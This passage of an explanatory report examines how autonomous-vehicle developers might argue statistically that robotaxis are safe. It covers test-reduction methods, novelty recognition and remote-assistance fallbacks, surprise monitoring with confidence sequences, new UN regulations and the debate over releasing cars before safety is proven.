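| Breaking down the acceptance criterion | Allow for hazardous actions that cause no harm | The chance of harm may depend on the system |
| Breaking down the hazardous behaviour | Measure a more common event that precedes it | Data from older systems may not apply |
| Redundancy | Test independent parts separately | The parts may fail together |
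| Lower confidence | Accept a greater risk of passing a bad system | The developer needs a good reason |
| Sequential testing | Decide as results arrive | It rarely shortens a test without failures |
| Bayesian statistics | Include earlier evidence | There is no standard way to choose the prior |
| High-yield routes | Drive where failures are more likely | Engineers can't yet correct the results reliably |
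| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolate from near misses | There are no clear rules for choosing a measure |
| Virtual road tests | Reuse recorded sensor data | New sensors may respond differently |
| Scenario-based testing | Stage selected situations | Nobody has agreed how much coverage is enough |

The first approach can greatly reduce the driving required. In the emergency braking example, the system had to drive 3 million kilometres without braking wrongly, assuming that every wrongful braking causes a collision. If only one in 20 does, the permitted rate of wrongful braking is 20 times higher, and the distance falls to 150,000 kilometres. But the one-in-20 figure also needs evidence, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that the method doesn't include the uncertainty in such figures.

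Redundancy can reduce the testing needed even further if the parts are independent. If two independent sensors each miss one object in 1,000, both would miss the same object only once in a million, and engineers could establish this by testing each sensor to the much easier one-in-1,000 standard. But if heavy rain also makes both miss the same object once in 100,000, the combined failure rate is about 11 times as high. An object unlike anything in either sensor's training data could also make both fail together.

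Sequential testing is more useful after a failure than before one, because it lets engineers continue a test they would otherwise have to restart. But Betschinske and colleagues show that at 99 percent confidence, its minimum distance can be shorter than the standard test's only if engineers accept at least a 92 percent chance of rejecting a system that meets the stricter target used in the sequential test.

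Developers already commonly run a limited form of virtual road test by replaying recorded sensor data through new software, which avoids repeating the drive after every update. The recordings become less reliable when the sensors change, because a camera with a different resolution or position would have recorded different data. They also can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new software's decisions. Betschinske and colleagues found a 2021 press release about a claimed method for converting old recordings for new sensors, but no public details of how it works.

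Testing on high-yield routes, where failures are more frequent, applies the idea of importance sampling to real roads. The weights are harder to calculate, though, because many features of a route can affect the car at once, and a route with many failures may not be what caused them. Leaving out conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive avoids this problem and still reduces the amount of driving needed.

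Betschinske and colleagues conclude that every approach has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace road testing. This conclusion doesn't appear to serve the interests of the research's funder, Continental, a car parts supplier that could benefit from shorter tests. The researchers consider extreme value analysis and the study of preceding events especially worth pursuing, because engineers can also learn from both how the system behaves.

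Developers could also combine approaches, such as by replaying recordings from difficult routes and counting the events that precede a failure. The savings might multiply, but the result would depend on the assumptions behind every approach used. Scenario-based testing, which Betschinske and colleagues expect to shape the future of validation, would still need road data to show which scenarios occur and whether the chosen set covers them.

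## How can a safety argument allow for continuing novelty?

No feasible amount of testing will reveal every kind of event a car will meet, but a safety argument can cover what happens when a new kind appears. The car may detect that something is unfamiliar and respond cautiously, for example by slowing down, stopping or asking a person for help. If it doesn't detect the novelty, it drives on as usual, which is often harmless. Developers can estimate how often each outcome leads to harm without listing the new kinds in advance.

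### Splitting the risk into factors

Let v be the number of novelties per mile and d the fraction that the car recognises. Let b be the fraction of recognised novelties in which the fallback fails and someone is harmed, and u the fraction of unrecognised novelties that harm someone. Then

harm rate = v × [d × b + (1 − d) × u].

Suppose a car meets one novelty per 100,000 miles and recognises 90 percent of novelties. The fallback fails and someone is harmed in 1 percent of recognised cases, and 5 percent of unrecognised novelties harm someone. The probability that a novelty harms someone is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.014, so novelty causes harm about once every 7.1 million miles.

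Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the type of harm. If harm means any injury, the rate is about a fifth of Waymo's reported injury crash rate. If it means a death, the rate is about 13 times the American average for human driving.

| Novelties recognised | Miles per harm, fallback fails in 1% of cases | Miles per harm, fallback fails in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
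| 50% | 3.3 million | 3.9 million |
| 90% | 7.1 million | 16.9 million |
| 99% | 9.6 million | 67 million |
| 100% | 10 million | 100 million |

If the fallback fails 1 percent of the time, even perfect recognition leaves one harm every 10 million miles. Halving that failure rate with recognition at 90 percent would do slightly better, at one harm every 10.5 million miles.

Recognising a novel situation reduces harm only if the fallback is safer than driving on. If the fallback failed in 10 percent of cases, a car that recognised every novelty would harm someone once per million miles, twice as often as a car that recognised none.

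The formula is exact only if u describes the novelties that the car misses. Suppose the car recognises every conspicuous novelty, such as a sofa in the road, but misses every subtle one, and a tenth of all novelties are subtle. Driving on regardless would do harm in 1 percent of conspicuous cases and 41 percent of subtle ones. The average over all novelties is still 5 percent, but u should be 41 percent because the car misses only the subtle ones. The true rate is then one harm per 2 million miles, whereas an engineer who measured each factor on a general sample would have calculated one per 7.1 million.

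Splitting the risk into factors saves driving when engineers test the factors on tracks, in simulators or on recorded data, where they choose the novelties themselves. Measuring every factor on the road would take more driving than testing the total risk directly, which would take only 21 million miles without harm. By the rule of three, showing that the fallback fails in at most 1 percent of cases takes 300 recognised novelties without a failure, or about 33 million miles. Showing that at most 5 percent of unrecognised novelties do harm takes 60 of them without harm, or 60 million miles.

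### Recognising the unfamiliar

The novelty rate, v, is the easiest factor to obtain, because Good-Turing methods can estimate it from a well-labelled log, while the recognition rate, d, is much harder to estimate.

Researchers usually test recognition by giving a detector images that contain objects missing from its training data. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) compared eight detectors on AnoVox, a large synthetic data set of driving scenes. Each detector marks the pixels that look abnormal, without assuming what the hazard will be. The researchers conclude that the approach transfers effectively to road scenes. They intend it to alert a human driver, whereas a robotaxi would have to choose its own response.

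Other detectors use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a method that, in the paper's examples, picked out armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats. Two earlier methods wrongly flagged tree trunks in forest scenes. The examples are encouraging, but they don't measure how often the new method would succeed on the road.

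Results on such tests may not carry over to real novelties. People chose the test objects because they were obviously out of place. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five standard benchmarks. Three focus on objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, and two on small obstacles such as boxes and debris. An officer's hand signal or a stop sign in a road worker's hand may contain no abnormal pixels, because only the combination of familiar elements is new.

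Many of the anomalies are also artificial. That detector learned from everyday objects that a program had resized and pasted at random into street scenes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, describes a benchmark that also inserts objects into existing driving images. A detector may learn to detect signs of pasting, such as sharp edges or the wrong lighting, and then do worse on a real sofa. The review adds that treating each pixel separately produces many false positives at the edges of ordinary objects.

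Researchers usually score anomaly detectors by pixels, but a safety argument has to be based on events. Suppose a test set contains a cow that fills 95,000 pixels and five boxes that fill 1,000 pixels each. A detector that finds the cow and misses every box has found 95 percent of the abnormal pixels but only one object in six. A common score is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95 percent of the abnormal ones. Researchers can find that threshold because they know where the anomalies in the test set are, but a developer has to set it before the car encounters anomalies on the road.

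False alarms matter more on the road than in these tests because real novelties are rare. Waymo's fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, or about 550,000 miles a day. With one false alarm per 100 miles and the novelty rate in the example, the fleet would have about 5,500 false alarms a day and five correct ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but lower the recognition rate.

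The best evidence would be the recognition rate on novelties from real driving, but someone has to find the ones that the car missed. A random sample of video containing 100 novelties would cover about 10 million miles, or about 330,000 hours at 30 miles per hour. Reviewers can save time by watching only hard braking, complaints and near misses, but they will then overlook unrecognised novelties that passed without incident. This makes u look too high, and may do the same to the recognition rate.

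### Help from a person

Once a robotaxi has recognised a problem, its fallback often includes a remote assistant. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without such assistants, except under very restricted conditions, and that their safety depends on four conditions:

1. The car must request help when it needs it. Koopman thinks this is far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
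2. The assistant must understand the situation, which may require reviewing what happened before the request, such as whether the car passed a "road closed" sign.
3. The assistant must have enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
4. The company must keep dangerous mistakes by assistants acceptably rare, through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often can't correct them.

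The available figures mainly concern the third condition. In February 2026, Waymo answered questions from Senator Ed Markey about its remote staff. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, at centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo says advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", and that the car usually resolves the issue by itself.

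Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. The average response time can still be much shorter. If 99 percent of requests take 5 seconds and 1 percent take two minutes, the average is about 6 seconds, but requests involving novel situations are more likely to be among the slow ones. Safety cases therefore need to include response times for difficult requests as well as the average.

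Even a quick answer from an assistant is too slow for a sudden danger, because a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 134 metres in ten seconds. The car must reach a safe speed or place before the assistant can help. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that, at a Senate hearing that month, Markey worried that overseas staff might have to intervene in a split second. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, replied that they give guidance and don't drive. That answers part of the concern, but it also means the staff can't rescue a car that has failed to slow down.

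Waymo's remote assistants can suggest a path or a lane, but the company says the car can reject the suggestion. Only a separate American team could move a stopped car, at 3 kilometres per hour, and by February that team had done so only in training.

A car's ability to reject an assistant's advice protects against suggestions the car can recognise as dangerous, but it gives little protection when the car requests help because its sensors left it uncertain. Koopman gives the example of a traffic light whose colour the car can't determine. A Waymo car failed in the same way in January, when it passed a school bus after an assistant wrongly said the bus's signals were off.

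Surges in demand, like the one during the San Francisco power cut, make the fallback less reliable. If 1,000 cars requested help at once and each answer took a minute, 70 assistants would need about 14 minutes to reach the last car. If 2 percent of recognised novelties come in such surges and half of the fallbacks then fail, the average fallback failure rate rises from 1 to about 2 percent, and the distance per harm drops from 7.1 to 4.4 million miles.

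Koopman urges companies to plan staffing for surges, and to prepare for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that traffic jams on 4 July added to public scrutiny of Waymo's cars. A company can add staff ahead of a public holiday, but it gets no warning of a substation fire.

Lawmakers have concentrated on keeping autonomous vehicles out of the way of emergency crews. Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders, and EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that operators will need licences and emergency response plans. A bill in Congress would set national standards for the same purpose, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first responders*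 (2026).

### Restricting where the car drives

Restricting the ODD lowers the novelty rate itself. Suppose freeways account for 10 percent of a fleet's miles and 30 percent of its novelties. Excluding freeways lowers the rate from one novelty per 100,000 miles to one per 129,000 and raises the distance per harm from 7.1 to 9.2 million miles. This calculation assumes that the cars don't make the same trips on city streets instead, where the extra miles would bring more novelties.

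A restriction is most reliable when the car or its operator can check the condition before the trip. A map shows which roads are freeways, and a forecast gives some warning of floods. But nobody can check in advance whether something unprecedented will happen on a street, so a restriction cannot exclude such streets. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) count among the basic sources of uncertainty the possibility that an unforeseen event may take a car outside its ODD without any sign that the car can detect.

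Developers also tend to choose restrictions in response to past surprises, as Waymo did after the flood and the closed freeway lanes. These restrictions prevent the same surprises from recurring while engineers work on a fix. They lower the rate of future surprises only if the excluded conditions would have produced surprises at a higher rate than the remaining ones.

### Counting surprises in service

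All of these factors can change after release, so the argument needs monitoring. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposes measuring the arrival rate of surprises. He counts an incident as a surprise if it reveals a gap in the requirements or an unknown feature of the environment. An ordinary software bug doesn't count, because the engineers already knew what the software should do.

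Someone therefore has to investigate each incident, including any disengagements used as data. A rising incident rate may mean that an update made the system worse or that the outside world has changed. Either way, developers have to revise the system or the description of its ODD.

The metric predicts only the near future. If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur about as often just after release. If none has occurred in hundreds of thousands of hours, hourly surprises are unlikely. Before deployment, Koopman would also want a good record of responding safely to surprises, since the rate of surprises will probably never reach zero.

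He says the metric is valid only if people are really looking for surprises. Suppose investigators review every near miss in the first year and find 80 percent of the surprises. If the company then halves the review effort and they find only 40 percent, the reported rate falls by half even though the roads and the car haven't changed. The error grows if managers treat the lower rate as a reason to cut reviews again.

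Two teams can estimate how many surprises they both missed by reviewing the same log independently. Suppose one team finds 40 surprises, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's surprises, so it probably found about half of all surprises, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams found 50, so they probably missed about 10. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same subtle events, or if the car never recorded some events. Outside reports can help identify those events, as when the Austin school district documented cars passing its buses.

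### Checking the record every day

A company that monitors its fleet will check the record continually, but ordinary confidence limits are valid only for an inspection planned in advance. Each extra check raises the probability of a misleading result. If a developer ran a separate test every week, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would have a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

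A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a limit for every point in the record, with at most a 5 percent chance that any of these limits is wrong, so the developer can inspect the record after every mile and stop whenever it likes.

We can build a simple one from an imaginary bet. A gambler stakes $1 against the claim that the failure rate is λ per mile. The stake grows by a fraction 0.9λ with each mile, and every failure takes away 90 percent of it. If λ is the true rate, the gains and losses balance on average, so the bet is fair. After n miles and m failures, the stake is

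0.1ᵐ × e^(0.9λn).

By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a $1 stake in a fair bet has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If it does reach $20, we can reject λ as the failure rate, whenever that happens. Setting the stake to 20 and solving for λ gives an upper limit of

(3.33 + 2.56m)/n.

| Failures so far | 95% limit at one planned mileage | 95% limit valid at every mile |
|---|---|---|
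| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.33/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 5.89/n |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 8.45/n |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 16.12/n |

If there are no failures, being able to check the results at any time requires only 11 percent more miles. The extra mileage grows with the number of failures, and the upper bound from this simple version never falls below about 2.6 times the observed failure rate. More elaborate versions combine many bets, and their bounds approach the true rate as the record grows.

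The same idea gives a rule for restricting a fleet. Suppose the safety case assumes at most one surprise per 100,000 miles. Before release, the developer defines a surprise and commits to bringing back safety drivers if the evidence against that assumption becomes strong enough. This time the imaginary stake doubles with every surprise and shrinks steadily between them, so that the bet is fair at the assumed rate. It reaches $20 when

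number of surprises ≥ 4.32 + 1.44 × (miles driven/100,000).

Under this rule, the developer must act after six surprises in the first 100,000 miles, 12 in the first 500,000, or 19 in the first million. At the assumed rate, the expected numbers are one, five and ten. If the assumption holds, the chance that the rule ever triggers is at most 5 percent, however long the fleet drives.

If surprises are three times as common as the developer assumed, the rule triggers after about 300,000 miles on average, and if they are twice as common, after more than 800,000. An increase of 30 percent may never trigger it, so a developer who cares about small increases needs a rule more sensitive to them, which would be slower to catch large ones.

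The rule relies on the Poisson model's assumptions, including that surprises occur independently. One storm could trigger the alarm by producing six surprises in an evening, so the developer should decide beforehand whether to count related surprises as one. A long quiet period also shrinks the imaginary stake, which delays the alarm if the rate rises later. The developer can avoid this by starting a new bet with each software release, but must then divide the 5 percent among the releases. Changing the threshold cannot compensate if people stop reporting surprises.

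Developers can also use the upper limits to decide when a fleet may grow, much as in confidence bootstrapping. In both uses, they have to set the rule before they see the results. Otherwise they could change the definition of a surprise when the count approaches the threshold.

### What standards and regulators require

ISO 21448 requires evidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues summarise its recommended methods, which include searching for new scenarios on real roads and running long tests with a fleet. The tests must represent the scenarios the system can reasonably be expected to encounter during its lifetime.

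The standard also requires a process for monitoring vehicles in use and checking whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. This is demanding if developers take it seriously. A company that assumed one novelty per 100,000 miles would have to compare that figure with the rate its cars encountered on the road.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, connects monitoring more closely to the safety case. Koopman and Wagner explain that each of its "safety performance indicators" relates directly to the safety case, and that they include earlier warning signs, such as near misses, as well as crashes. In the factorised argument, a developer could monitor the novelty rate, the recognition rate and the fallback failure rate separately, and so learn which assumption had failed before anyone was hurt.

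Under the draft of ISO/TS 5083, road tests would be too short to cover unknown hazards without other evidence.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the members adopted identical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals, but the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) had asked for public comments on the draft.

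The rules under the 1958 treaty are not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the draft becomes Regulation No. 185 unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the other main duties: an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, credible test environments, a recorder for safety data, and continuous monitoring and reporting. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, reports in *ADS* (2026) that the version of the rules for the 1998 treaty combines virtual, track and road tests with a full safety case.

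GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is a sensible approach to novelty, since a fixed test can include only events that its writers thought of. But it gives authorities more to judge, and two of them could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. A guidance document dated 13 November, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is meant to make their decisions more consistent. The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

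### Deploying before the proof is complete

Monitoring after release does not determine how much evidence a developer needs before release. Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem in which only large-scale operation can reduce the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is too large to justify large-scale operation. If hazardous events have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any company can afford.

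Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer that has run 10 billion miles of simulation, based on 100 million miles of road data, and 10 million miles of road tests. Suppose there are 100 kinds of event that each occur once per 100 million miles. About 37 of them will be missing from the data, and together those 37 will occur about once per 2.7 million miles. Even if nobody died in the 10 million test miles, the upper limit on the car's death rate would be about 27 times the human rate. Such a developer can believe that the car is safe only, in Koopman and Wagner's words, "as far as they know".

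They call their solution "positive trust balance". The usual goal, a positive risk balance, is for the car to be at least as safe as human drivers. Under positive trust balance, a developer may release a car when the evidence gives reason to expect that it will meet that goal, even though confidence is still low. The developer must also do as much testing and analysis as is practicable, engineer the car rigorously, keep improving it using operating data, and maintain a strong safety culture.

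Under these conditions, a developer cannot release a car it suspects is dangerous and wait for deaths to prove it, or release a low-quality car and promise to improve it with later updates. The developer must respond to every incident, including near misses, because a near miss can reveal a problem before it causes a serious crash.

Suppose there are 100 serious near misses for every death, and a new car is ten times as deadly as human drivers. In its first million miles, it would have about 11 near misses, compared with about one for a car as safe as human drivers, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.11. Monitoring could therefore expose the car before it killed anyone, but only if its most dangerous failures cause near misses first, which a failure to detect pedestrians may not.

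Koopman and Wagner accept that a car released in this way may be riskier than anyone wants. An obvious objection is that pedestrians and other drivers bear this risk without having agreed to it, and they receive few of the benefits of a robotaxi ride. The developer earns the revenue and decides whether the evidence is good enough.

Koopman's own later work supports this objection. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines robotaxis that eliminate passenger deaths but triple the risk to pedestrians. Total deaths would fall, but he doubts that pedestrians would accept the trade. He therefore treats the average death rate as one of several requirements, which also include obeying traffic law and not shifting substantial risk onto an identifiable group.

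If the new cars are safer, delaying their release also leads to deaths, because human drivers will have fatal crashes that an earlier release would have prevented. This is a strong argument against delay when the cars' expected death rate is clearly below the human one, but a high probability of being safer doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a car has a 90 percent chance of being twice as safe as human drivers and a 10 percent chance of being ten times as deadly. Its expected death rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.45 times the human rate. It would fail Koopman and Wagner's test even though it is probably safer than human drivers.

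A small pilot with a published stopping rule, as in confidence bootstrapping, exposes the public to much less risk than a national launch and still provides data that no test could. Koopman and Wagner support pilots, but they rely on safety culture to ensure that the developer acts on the results. Their case would be stronger if a regulator could see the incident data and enforce the stopping rule, because the developer may lose money by stopping.
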